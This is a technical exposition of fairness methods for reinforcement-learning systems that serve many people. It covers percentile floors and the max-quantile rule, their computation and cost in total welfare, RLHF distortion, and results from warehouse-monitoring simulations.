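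Drawing random action probabilities in each state and calculating the resulting policy's returns is quick and gives independent draws, but it usually samples from a different reference distribution, as it does in the two-step task. This method is exact only in special cases, such as when the system visits each state equally often whatever it does and the program draws each state's action probabilities uniformly from all possible lotteries.

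Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies for their warehouse simulation, fitted a smooth S-shaped curve (a generalized logistic function) to each person's returns, and read the floors from the curves. Each curve fills the gaps between sampled returns, but it extrapolates above the best sampled policy. Only 500 of the 500,000 policies lie above the 99.9th percentile.

The search also has trouble with very high floors. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* notes that the search in the warehouse simulation had a precision of 0.1 percentage points, so 99.9% was the highest floor it could find. When a search reaches the highest floor it can find, many policies may still meet the floors, which gives the tie-breaking in step 6 more influence than it should have.

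### Size and running time

The warehouse simulation has five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or in an incident, so there are 3^5 = 243 states. At each step, the system can monitor one warehouse or none, which gives six actions. The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, or 1,458 in total, which a modern solver handles easily.

Every rule that Alamdari and colleagues tested took less than ten minutes for ten people on a server with a 32-core processor and 258 gibibytes of memory. Sampling the 500,000 policies and calculating their returns took up to two hours for each simulated environment, even with 20 processes running in parallel.

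The program would have about 650,000 variables with ten warehouses instead of five, and about 230 million with fifteen. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. The developer also needs to know the probability of every transition, which means 354,294 numbers in the small simulation. Nobody could list all these probabilities for a language model talking with its users.

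If a system is small but its transition probabilities are unknown, the developer can estimate them and keep the linear structure. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for a different family of fairness objectives. While the system is still learning, the method loosens the conditions on occupancy measures to allow for uncertainty, which encourages exploration. If only a fixed set of past data is available, the method constructs a pessimistic model, under which a policy's value is very likely to be lower than its true value. Pessimism would suit floors well, because a policy that meets a floor under a lower estimate of its return also meets it in reality.

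### Training on one reward at a time

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* replaces the linear program with repeated use of standard policy optimization, which requires only acting in the environment and observing the results. Any algorithm that can train a policy to maximize a single reward will work.

The first step is to train the best policy for each of the n people and record the returns that all n people get from it. The results form an n-by-n table whose rows are the corners of K*, a set of mixtures. The method uses K* as its reference because nearly worthless policies can make up most of the occupancy polytope.

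Sampling K* then requires only arithmetic. When no row is a weighted sum of the others, K* is a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions), and the program can sample it exactly uniformly. It takes −ln of n independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which gives n independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then divides each draw by the sum of all n and uses the results as weights on the n rows. The joint density of the draws, e^(−(α_1 + … + α_n)), depends only on their sum, so after the division all sets of weights are equally likely. Sorting the sampled returns gives the floors, as before.

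If some rows depend on others, the algorithm uses hit-and-run sampling instead. This takes on the order of n³ steps, each of which requires solving a small linear program, but the amount of computation still doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Noise in the estimated rewards makes the simplex case far more common.

To test a level q together with a target U for total return, the algorithm gives each person a weight w_i and the target a weight u, then repeats two steps for T rounds:

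1. Train a policy π^t to maximize Σ (w_i + u) · J_i(π). This is an ordinary training run with Σ (w_i + u) · R_i as its reward.
2. Multiply each person's weight by exp(η · (v_i − J_i(π^t))), where η is a small step size, and update u according to how far the total return is from U.

The next round gives more weight to anyone below their floor and less to anyone above it. The output is an equal mixture of all T policies. With T = log(n + 1)/ε², up to a constant factor, the paper guarantees that the mixture is (q − ε)-quantile fair and has a total return of at least U − ε, if the floors and target are achievable. A bisection over q and U then finds the best pair.

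Updates of this kind are much older than fair reinforcement learning. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) present a single algorithm that generalizes versions from many fields, and note that the proofs usually rely on an exponential potential function. Here, the total weight is that function.

Leave out the target U for simplicity, and suppose some policy meets every floor. Its weighted return is at least the weighted sum of the floors, whatever the weights. The policy that training finds has the highest weighted return of all, so

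Σ w_i · (v_i − J_i(π^t)) ≤ 0.

If the returns are scaled so that each gap v_i − J_i is between −1 and 1, the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² shows that a round multiplies the total weight by at most 1 + η². Starting from n, the total is therefore at most n · e^(η²T) after T rounds. No person's weight can exceed the total, and each person's weight equals e raised to η times the sum of their gaps. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

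average gap ≤ (ln n)/(ηT) + η.

The best choice of η makes the right side 2√((ln n)/T), which falls to ε after 4(ln n)/ε² rounds.

The first inequality also provides a quick test for floors that are too high. If the best policy for some set of weights has a weighted return below the weighted sum of the floors, no policy can meet all the floors. For example, suppose Ana and Ben each have a floor of 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, but no policy gives them more than 0.5 on average. The test with equal weights then shows in one round that no policy can meet both floors.

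Suppose their floors are 0.5 each, the median in K*. With equal weights, every mixture of A and B has the same weighted return. If the first run settles on "always A", Ana is 0.5 above her floor and Ben is 0.5 below his. With η = 0.2, Ana's weight falls to 0.905 and Ben's rises to 1.105, so the second run produces "always B". The weights then return to 1, and the runs can keep alternating. The mixture of these policies gives each person their action half the time, as it should, but each policy alone leaves either Ana or Ben with nothing.

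In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) raise this issue for a similar algorithm. They suggest counting only the shortfalls, so that one policy's surplus for Ana can't cancel another's deficit. Every policy in the mixture would then have to meet the floors itself. But a penalty on shortfalls isn't a weighted sum of rewards, so the developer can't pass it directly to a routine that optimizes a single reward.

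If the developer can list the states, averaging the occupancy measures of the T policies gives a single policy with the same returns as the mixture. In a larger system, the developer could train a new policy to imitate the mixture's actions in each state. A perfect imitation has the same average occupancy measure and therefore the same returns. For Ana and Ben, both approaches produce a policy that chooses between A and B at random each time, instead of committing to one at the start.

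Eaton and colleagues study an algorithm that protects groups within a population. In each round, a "learner" trains on a weighted reward, and a "regulator" increases the weight on groups below a minimum. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, so the regulator can't check each one. It needs only a routine that finds the group with the largest shortfall.

In a test of a simple version, the system moves around a small network, and each node's reward goes to the group that the node belongs to. Without floors, the best policy is to go to one of the best-connected nodes and stay there, which leaves the other groups with almost no reward. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for each of three groups, the mixture met all three floors after a few rounds. For this version, convergence is proven only in the limit and can be exponentially slow in the worst case.

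### How many training runs it takes

For ten people and ε = 0.05, the formula log(n + 1)/ε² gives about 960 rounds. Increasing the number of people to a thousand only raises this to about 2,800, but reducing ε to 0.01 for ten people raises it to about 24,000. Each round is a complete training run, and the search repeats the whole procedure for several levels of q and U.

Thousands of training runs are feasible in the warehouse simulation because each run is small. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* reports a total of about ten minutes on a laptop, compared with about two hours on the server that Alamdari and colleagues used. Part of the saving comes from switching to K*, which removes the need to sample the occupancy polytope. The same switch would also speed up a linear program. For a large language model, thousands of full training runs would be infeasible. A developer would have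 to start each run from the previous policy and train it only briefly, and the guarantee would then depend on how close each run came to the best weighted return. If every run falls short of that return by at most some amount, the average gaps grow by no more than that amount.

The derivation above also limits only the gap in return, and a small gap in return can be a large gap in percentiles. Suppose 101 people each want a different action. The median floor in K* is then a return of about 0.007, so with ε = 0.01 the bound allows a policy that gives someone nothing. With ε = 0.001, a person just within the bound would be at about the 45th percentile, which is tolerable, but the formula gives 4.6 million rounds. A developer should therefore consider the spread of each person's returns when choosing ε, and calculate the percentiles of the final mixture instead of relying on the bound.

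The floors come from mixtures of people's favorites, but the training runs can use any policy. Suppose the system has a fourth action that both Ana and Ben value at 0.9, on a scale where their favorites are worth 1. This action isn't in either person's best policy, so K* doesn't change and "half A, half B" is still at the 50th percentile for both. The training runs can find the fourth action, which puts both people at their 90th percentile.

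### Promising everyone or pleasing the most people

Computing a policy that satisfies as many people as possible is often much harder than computing one that satisfies everyone. Alamdari and colleagues show this first for the plurality rule, which maximizes the number of people who get their best possible policy.

The hardness proof starts from a network of n people and creates one state for each link. In that state, the system has two actions, one favoring each of the two linked people. A person gets their best possible policy only if the system chooses the action that favors them in every state they are involved in, so two linked people can never both be fully satisfied. Finding the policy that fully satisfies the most people is therefore the same as finding the largest set of people with no links between them, which is the maximum independent set problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time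 algorithm can guarantee fully satisfying even roughly 1/√n of the largest possible number of people.

Finding a policy that puts as many people as possible at or above a given percentile is NP-hard for any percentile above 7/8. The proof uses MAX-2SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions of the form "x or y" as possible. Each variable becomes a state where the system chooses between "true" and "false". Each condition becomes three people, one for each way to satisfy it (both true, only x true, and only y true).

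Each person's return is the sum of the probabilities of the two choices they want. Under the uniform reference, a sum of 1.5 is at the 7/8 level. To exceed 1.5, both probabilities must be greater than one half, so the system must favor one value for each variable. At most one of the three people can then be satisfied, and only if the values it favors satisfy the condition. The maximum number of people that any policy can put above that level therefore equals the maximum number of conditions that any set of values can satisfy.

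In the same environment, the highest floor that the system can guarantee everyone is easy to find. It is 50%, because the people who want "only x true" and "only y true" have opposite preferences. The system can reach this floor by tossing a coin in every state.

The difference comes from the shape of the set of acceptable policies. When everyone's floor must hold, that set is an intersection of convex sets, so it is convex and a solver can search it efficiently. When some people may go unsatisfied, the solver must also determine whom to leave out, and with 100 people there are about 10^30 possible groups to satisfy. The set may also not be convex. For example, if the aim is to put at least one of Ana and Ben at their 90th percentile, the acceptable lotteries lie in two separate corners of the triangle, and a mixture of one from each corner may be in neither.

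Under the uniform reference, some policy satisfies everyone when the level is at or below 1/e, so the two problems have the same answer. The hardness proof doesn't cover levels between 1/e and 7/8. Alamdari and colleagues solve the approval rule with a mixed-integer program, which adds one yes-or-no variable per person to the linear program and enforces a person's floor only when their variable is "yes". This was fast enough with ten people, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of people.

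They also consider the Borda count, which in this setting maximizes the sum of everyone's percentiles, and suspect that finding the best policy is NP-hard here too. Each person's percentile follows an S-shaped curve as their return increases, and a sum of such curves can have many local peaks. If the best policy puts everyone past the steepest part of their curve, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve. Otherwise, the max-quantile policy can serve as an approximation. If it puts all n people at percentile q or higher, their percentiles sum to at least qn, and no policy can exceed n.

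## What the floors cost in total welfare

The algorithm in the previous section ends by choosing, among the policies that meet every floor, the one with the highest total return. Without the floors, the system could often reach a higher total. Let W* be the highest total that any policy can reach, and W_q the highest total among policies that put everyone at percentile q or above. The cost of the floor is

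1 − W_q / W*,

the share of the best attainable total that the system gives up. Operations researchers call this quantity the price of fairness.

Measuring how much a percentile floor reduces total welfare requires a common scale of welfare, even though setting the floor does not. Suppose two Anas want A, Ben wants B, and a favorite action is worth 1 to each of them. A median floor then lowers the highest possible total by 15%. If B is worth 1.9 to Ben, the same floor lowers it by 1.5%. If B is worth 10 to him, always doing B gives the highest total, so the floor protects the Anas instead, and the loss is 23%. The percentage loss also depends on the scale's zero point. Adding 1 to everyone's return in the original example changes nobody's preferences, but reduces the loss from 15% to 6%.

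Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use normalized returns, which run from 0 for a person's worst policy to 1 for their best. Alamdari and colleagues point out that this normalization doesn't affect rules based on rankings. Summing normalized returns, however, treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for everyone, which is a moral assumption.

### The cost curve on three actions

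With two Anas and one Ben, a lottery that gives B probability b and A the rest has a total of 2(1 − b) + b, or 2 − b. The highest total is 2, from always doing A. To put Ben at percentile q, the system must choose B with probability at least 1 − √(1 − q), so the floor costs

(1 − √(1 − q)) / 2.

If m people, rather than two, want A, total welfare is m − (m − 1)b, where b is Ben's share of the system's time. The group loses a fraction (1 − 1/m)b of the maximum total, m.

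| Floor for everyone | Minimum probability of B | Cost with two Anas | Cost with 100 Anas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 13.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 36.8% (1/e) | 20.5% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 14.6% | 29.0% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 49.5% |

The table stops at 75% because the Anas have floors too, and above that level no lottery can satisfy both sides. Total welfare falls faster as the floor rises. With two Anas, going from no floor to the 10th percentile lowers total welfare by 2.6 percentage points, while going from the 65th to the 75th lowers it by 4.6.

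The percentage of total welfare lost nearly doubles as the number of Anas grows from two to 100. A median floor reserves 29.3% of the system's time for B however many people want A, and each of them loses that share. Ben's gain offsets half of their combined loss when there are two Anas, but only 1% when there are 100.

More dissenters increase the welfare loss if they want different things. If 98 people want A, one wants B and one wants C, a median floor reserves 58.6% of the time for the two dissenters' choices and lowers total welfare by 58%. As the number of actions grows, with a single dissenter favoring each added one, the reserved share approaches ln 2, or about 69%.

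All these figures also depend on the reference distribution. If the system with 100 Anas and one Ben has eight more actions that nobody wants, a median floor lowers total welfare by only 6.6%, because it guarantees Ben much less. If the developer calculates percentiles over K*, the mixtures of people's favorite policies, the same floor guarantees him B half the time and lowers total welfare by 49.5%. A small loss from a median floor may therefore only mean that the median outcome is low.

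A floor can also leave total welfare unchanged. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values A at 1, C at slightly less and B at 0, while the other half has the values of A and B swapped. If C is worth 0.9 to everyone, "always C" has the highest total and puts everyone at their 90th percentile, so no floor up to that level reduces total welfare.

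### A floor works like extra votes

The linear program that finds the policy maximizes Σ J_i(d) over the points d of the occupancy polytope that satisfy J_i(d) ≥ v_i for every person. Along with the solution, a solver returns a multiplier λ_i for each floor, which is the rate at which the highest possible total welfare falls as v_i rises. If the solution gives someone more than their floor requires, their multiplier is zero.

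By the duality theorem of linear programming, the same solution also maximizes

Σ (1 + λ_i) · J_i(d)

over all policies, with no floors at all. Meeting the floors is therefore equivalent to giving some people extra weight in the sum, and λ_i is the extra weight that person i gets.

With two Anas and one Ben, the solution mixes A and B. A mixture can maximize a weighted sum only if the two actions tie, and A has a total weight of 2 from the two Anas, so Ben must also have a weight of 2. With 100 Anas, his weight must be 100. The floor then requires the system to raise Ben's return slightly even though this lowers the Anas' total return by 100 times as much.

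The system still needs the floors even when this weight is known. At a weight of 99, Ben gets nothing, and at 101, he gets B all the time. At exactly 100, every mixture of A and B is equally good, so only the floor determines which one the system follows.

Guaranteeing a floor usually reduces total welfare less when the system makes several kinds of decisions. Suppose there are two kinds, equally common, each with two actions. The 100 Anas want the opposite of what Ben wants in both. Each Ana has 90% of her stake in the first kind, while Ben cares about both equally. The system can bring Ben to his median by choosing the action he wants in every decision of the second kind. This reduces total welfare by 9.5%, compared with 49.5% when there is only one kind of decision.

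The multipliers show the point past which raising Ben's floor lowers total welfare much faster. Up to the median, Ben counts as much as 20 people. Raising his floor further requires changing the decisions that matter to the Anas, and he would then count as much as 180. A developer who sees a jump like that could set the floor just below it, or check whether the rewards inferred for Ben are accurate before giving them so much weight.

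### People who barely care

Suppose the system is a household assistant, and A is a warning service that would save each of the two Anas 100 days of illness a year. Ben would rather have music, and having it all the time would be worth as much to him as avoiding one day of illness. A median floor removes 29.3% of the warnings, so the Anas together have about 59 more days of illness a year, while Ben gains the equivalent of seven hours of health. The floor appears to reduce total welfare by 15% when measured in normalized returns, but the reduction is 29% when measured in days.

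Ben would have the same floor even if the music were worth just a minute of health to him. The floor would disappear only if he were exactly indifferent, because Alamdari and colleagues leave out people who have no preference between policies. An arbitrarily small preference can therefore make the other people lose a large fixed amount of welfare.

The standard case for adding up utilities is a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarizes it, the theorem assumes that each user's preferences over gambles and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that society's preferences treat users symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between options whenever every user is. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of users' utilities. Anyone who prefers floors has to reject one of the conditions.

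The max-quantile rule drops the requirement that society follow expected utility theory. If Ana wants A and Ben wants B, "always A" and "always B" are equally bad under the rule, since each leaves someone at percentile 0, but an even mixture ranks above both. Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. Departing from the theory here seems reasonable, because dividing the system's time between A and B is fairer than either extreme.

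Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply a common scale for people's utilities. A person's choices between gambles determine their utilities only up to a multiplier and a constant, so someone must decide how Ana's units compare with Ben's before a sum can treat them symmetrically. This is easy in the household example, because days of illness are a unit that both people understand. It is much harder when the system has only rewards inferred from people's behavior.

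### Floors as protection against a wrong scale

Floors limit how much total welfare can be lost by misjudging how much each person has at stake. Suppose a policy gives everyone a normalized return of at least r, and let s_i be the true importance of the gap between person i's worst and best policies. Measured from each person's worst policy, the true total is at least r · Σ s_i. No policy can achieve more than Σ s_i, so this policy achieves at least a share r of the best possible total, whatever the true values of s_i are.

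With the Anas and Ben, a median floor therefore guarantees at least 29.3% of the best possible total welfare, however each person's welfare is scaled. Maximizing the sum of normalized returns guarantees no minimum share, because it leaves Ben with zero. If B turns out to be a treatment he needs to survive, almost all the welfare at stake is lost.

This argument applies to worst cases, not to averages. Suppose either Ana or Ben has stakes of 10 and the other has stakes of 1, and the developer has to guess whose are higher. Without floors, the system follows the guess completely, and total welfare is 10 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. With a median floor, the totals are 7.4 and 3.6, respectively. The floor raises the average only if the developer guesses wrong more than half the time.

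More generally, if a developer can assign probabilities to the possible scales, the expected total is also a weighted sum, with each person's expected stake as their weight. A floor can only lower that sum or leave it unchanged. Uncertainty about the scale supports floors only for someone who can't assign these probabilities, or who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about the average.

Floors don't have to be as high as possible, and the developer can choose the policy with the highest total welfare among those that meet them. With 100 Anas and one Ben, a floor at the 10th percentile reduces total welfare by 5% and still rules out the policies Ben likes least. A developer might also use rough judgments of importance. They may not know whether an Ana's stake is 50 or 200 times Ben's, but still be confident that illness matters more than music. Setting a lower floor for plainly minor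 interests would answer most of the household objection, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate how important their interests are, which percentile floors otherwise avoid.

### How much welfare comparisons lose anyway

The welfare lost to a floor is measured against W*, which the developer may be unable to reach. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate how far short a system can fall when it learns only from people's choices between pairs of answers. They define a training method's distortion as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

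In their model, each person assigns each answer x a value u(x) between 0 and 1 and prefers answer x to answer y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). At β = 5, someone who values two answers at 0.1 and 0 chooses the better one 62% of the time, and someone who values them at 1 and 0 does so 99% of the time. The better answer leads by 24 percentage points in the first case and 99 in the second, so a difference in value ten times as large produces a lead only four times as large.

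Now suppose 81% of people value x at 0.1 and y at 0, while the other 19% value y at 1 and x at 0. Answer x wins slightly more than half of all comparisons, although y provides 2.3 times as much average utility. No method can reliably correct for this when each person supplies a single comparison, because different populations can produce identical data. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

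(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is the rate at which comparisons reflect very small differences in utility, divided by the rate at which they reflect the largest one. It equals 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The more reliably people choose the answer they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues note that there would be no such loss if people voted for each option with probability equal to its utility, because the vote counts would then estimate total utility directly.

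Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by looking for a distribution of answers that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reexamines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The analysis focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before training.

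At β = 5, a distortion of 2.5 means losing 60% of the attainable welfare, more than any floor loses in the cost table. The comparison is loose because 60% is a worst case over all populations, while the table describes one small example. Floors don't avoid the problem, because a developer needs each person's rewards to calculate their percentiles. The model also makes summing rewards look better than it should by assuming the same β for everyone, when some people choose more carelessly than others.

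A system that can treat people differently avoids much of the conflict. With separate policies for the 100 Anas and Ben, everyone gets their favorite action, and the total is 101 instead of 100. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to protect groups of users whom a language model can recognize from their settings or past conversations. The groups may overlap, but a user who belongs to two of them still gets a single distribution of answers. As the number of comparisons grows, their method gives every group an average utility within the distortion limit above, measured against the best single distribution for that group.

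At β = 5, this guarantees each group at least 39% of what it could have had. The guarantee approaches 100% for a group whose members share a favorite answer, provided the model is allowed to give that answer every time. In a simulation based on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback. A system that controls something people share, such as which warehouse to inspect, can't separate them in this way.

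### Other rules for a shared policy

Several older rules also trade total welfare against protection for individuals. They work directly on returns, usually without percentiles.

Maximin on normalized returns makes the lowest return as high as possible. With Anas and Ben, maximin and the max-quantile rule both split the time evenly, because everyone's returns have the same distribution. With Ana and Dov, who dislikes only A, maximin still divides the time evenly between A and the other actions, while the max-quantile rule gives A only 29.3%. By the argument about scales above, maximin guarantees the largest possible share of the best total when the true stakes are completely unknown.

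Nash bargaining maximizes the product of people's gains over some fallback. Zhong and colleagues use each person's worst outcome as the fallback, and mention the results of an existing policy as an alternative. Doubling Ana's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so the choice stays the same. With m Anas and one Ben, the product is (1 − b)^m · b, where b is the share of the time Ben gets B. It is highest at b = 1/(m + 1), so Ben gets B a third of the time with two Anas and about 1% of the time with 100.

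| Rule | Time on B, two Anas | Cost | Time on B, 100 Anas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest total in the proportional veto core | 18.4% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nash bargaining | 33.3% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Median floor | 29.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Maximin, or max-quantile | 50% | 25% | 50% | 49.5% |

Under Nash bargaining and the core, the cost of protecting a lone dissenter fades as the majority grows, because the protection does too. Nash bargaining still promises something to everyone. At its solution π*, no other policy π can satisfy

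Σ J_i(π) / J_i(π*) > n,

since moving slightly toward such a policy would raise the product. If we take π to be one person's favorite policy, it follows that π* gives that person at least 1/n of their best return. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related guarantee of 1/n of what each person would get under a maximin policy.

Mandal and Gan also show that the Nash product is essentially the only measure that satisfies four conditions. It must rise when someone gains and nobody loses, stay the same when people's names are swapped, vary continuously, and compare two policies using only the ratio of each person's returns under them. The minimum return fails the first condition because helping someone who isn't the worst off leaves it unchanged, and it fails the last because doubling Ben's rewards can change who is worst off. Normalizing returns first removes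 that dependence on units. The Nash product still needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to someone's returns changes the ratios.

Generalized Gini welfare sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the lowest returns. It applies the formula for rank-dependent utility across people instead of across one person's possible outcomes. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) require positive, strictly decreasing weights in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Any transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one then counts as an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. Percentile floors lack this property because inequality above the floors has no effect on the choice.

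Gini weights may still give Ben no protection. While he is the worst off, each increase in b adds to his return and takes the same amount from every Ana. The rule therefore leaves him with nothing if his weight, the largest, is less than half of the total, and jumps to an even split if it is more than half. With 100 Anas, his weight must exceed all of theirs combined to protect him, which is the same condition as in the multipliers.

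Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of averages that connects several of these rules through a single number p. The sum is at p = 1, the Nash product at p = 0, and maximin at p = −∞. With m Anas and one Ben, the rule chooses B with probability

b = 1 / (1 + m^(1/(1−p))).

Matching a median floor takes p ≈ 0.2 with two Anas and p ≈ −4.2 with 100. A developer who fixes p chooses how much inequality to tolerate, without knowing what any individual will get. A developer who sets a floor instead chooses the minimum each individual will get, without knowing how much inequality that allows.

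Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies. They suggest computing a short list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p, so that decision-makers can compare actual results. In a public health example, three policies were enough to get at least 60% of the best possible value at every p. A developer could do the same with floors by showing stakeholders the policies that result from floors at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles, and how much total welfare each policy gives up.

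### How bad the cost can get

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved general limits on these costs in 2011. When everyone's best possible return is the same, as it is after normalization, and the set of possible returns is convex, maximin never costs n people more than

1 − 4n / (n + 1)².

The worst-case loss in total welfare is 25% for three people, 67% for ten and 96% for 101, so the example of two Anas and one Ben is a worst case for three people.

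The limit comes from mixing policies. Let S be the highest total, and let u_i be person i's return from the policy that achieves it. Suppose we follow that policy for a share t of the time and each person i's favorite for a share t(1 − u_i). Person i then gets at least t · u_i + t(1 − u_i) = t. The shares add up to t(n − S + 1), so t can be as high as 1/(n − S + 1). Maximin guarantees everyone at least this much, so its total is at least n/(n − S + 1). The ratio of this bound to S is lowest when S = (n + 1)/2.

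Maximin reduces total welfare the most when about half the people agree and the rest all want different things. If 51 people want A and 50 each want a different action, maximin gives each of the 51 actions 1/51 of the time. Total welfare is then 1.98, compared with 51 from always doing A. With Nash bargaining among n people, the share of total welfare lost is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, which is 81% for 100 people. This loss occurs when ten people agree and the other 90 all want different things. The ten get their action 10% of the time and each of the others gets theirs 1% of the time, for a total of 1.9 instead of 10.

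*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) gives exact limits for Nash bargaining with any number of people (the 2011 formula is exact only when √n is a whole number), and extends both results to people whose best returns differ. The limits rise as those differences grow. Without normalization, suppose A is worth 1 to Ana and B is worth 0.01 to Ben. Maximin then equalizes their returns by choosing B 99% of the time, which gives up 98% of the total to help Ben, who has less to gain.

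These limits don't cover percentile floors, but the max-quantile rule can do just as badly. In the group of 101, it also chooses each action 1/51 of the time and loses 96% of total welfare, while everyone is at their 63rd percentile. Lowering the floor to the median lets the system choose A 31% of the time and reduces the loss to 67%, and a floor at 1/e reduces it to 45%. Raising the floor from the median to the 63rd percentile adds 29 percentage points to the loss, so a developer should check how the loss changes with the floor before insisting on the highest one that everyone can have.

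### The guarantee on the Borda score

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score, which is the sum of everyone's percentiles. Since there is always a policy that gives everyone at least the 1/e quantile, the max-quantile rule achieves at least about 37% of the highest score.

The Borda score doesn't measure total welfare, because a sum of percentiles doesn't show how much return people gain or lose. With 100 people who have Ana's preferences and one who has Ben's, a median floor lowers the Borda score by 8% from its maximum but lowers total normalized returns by 29%. The Borda score falls less because getting A 71% of the time still puts each of the 100 at the 91st percentile, since few random lotteries give A more often.

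In the group of 101 people, the theorem guarantees the max-quantile policy at least 63% of the highest Borda score, but its total return is less than 4% of what the system could achieve. The gap can be even wider for a policy that only meets a floor. Suppose there are 101 actions and everyone wants A. A policy that chooses A 4.5% of the time is at everyone's 99th percentile, so it gets at least 99% of the highest Borda score, but it provides only 4.5% of the welfare of "always A". The developer avoids this by choosing the policy with the highest total return among those that meet the floors, which here is "always A".

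## Testing a claimed guarantee

Two experiments so far have tested the max-quantile rule directly, both with simulated people and warehouses. They show how people fare under the rule when the system has their correct rewards. Whether a guarantee holds for real people also depends on how the developer learned their preferences and whether those people told the truth.

### Six rules in five warehouses

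In the warehouse simulation, monitoring a warehouse returns it to normal. At each step, every other warehouse has a 50% to 80% chance of moving one stage closer to an incident. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points, depending on the warehouse, whenever one of them has an incident that the system isn't attending to. Everyone also loses one point whenever the system monitors a warehouse.

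Alamdari and colleagues then multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people, which built the problem of scale into the test. With ten people, the same incident can take 40 times as many points from one person as from another, although both want much the same thing.

In one scenario, five people each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people each care about a random subset. The researchers averaged the results over ten randomly generated environments, and used two measures of normalized returns. The Gini index,

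Σ_i Σ_j |J_i − J_j| / (2n · Σ_i J_i),

is 0 when everyone has the same return and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is here the geometric mean of the returns, which falls toward zero if anyone gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest total) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (maximin) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
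| 80%-approvals | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90%-approvals | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The four rules that use percentiles did better than the other two on both measures. Max-quantile gave the most equal returns in both scenarios. With five people, it led Borda by only about one standard error, so the two were effectively tied, but with ten people it led by nearly four. Borda and both approval rules had higher Nash welfare than max-quantile with ten people, but by less than one standard error each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that max-quantile produces more equal returns in the larger group, but only weak evidence that it reduces Nash welfare in doing so.

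The egalitarian rule did badly because it compared raw returns, so it concentrated on people whose random factor made their losses look large. Alamdari and colleagues didn't test maximin on normalized returns, which would have been a much stronger competitor. With five people who each care about a different warehouse, that rule should make normalized returns almost exactly equal, because if one person were above the minimum, the system could raise the minimum by moving some monitoring from that person's warehouse to the others. Its Gini index would be close to 0, below max-quantile's 0.019.

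The results therefore support using a rule that doesn't depend on the scale of people's rewards, but they don't show that percentiles work better than normalized returns. The floors also came from fitted curves, so a poor fit would have set some people's floors at the wrong level. Neither the Gini index nor Nash welfare would reveal this.

### The same warehouses with a narrower reference set

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* repeats the ten-person test with percentiles counted over K*, the set of mixtures of the ten people's favorite policies. It also reruns the original method for comparison. The following figures come from a third-party summary of the paper.

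| | Counted over K* | Counted over the occupancy polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest percentile | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| Nash welfare | 0.701 | 0.654 |
| Gini index | 0.087 | 0.066 |

The higher percentile is less informative because so many policies in the polytope are bad for everyone that beating 99.9% of them is easy. The search also could not report a level above 99.9%, so a policy that barely reached that level would have received the same score as one that far exceeded it.

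A percentile of 88.3% in K* means that each person likes the chosen policy at least as much as 88.3% of the compromises between people's favorites. If ten people wanted ten entirely different actions, no policy in K* could give all of them more than the 61st percentile. The higher figure suggests that the simulated people's interests overlapped considerably, so one policy could serve several of them at once.

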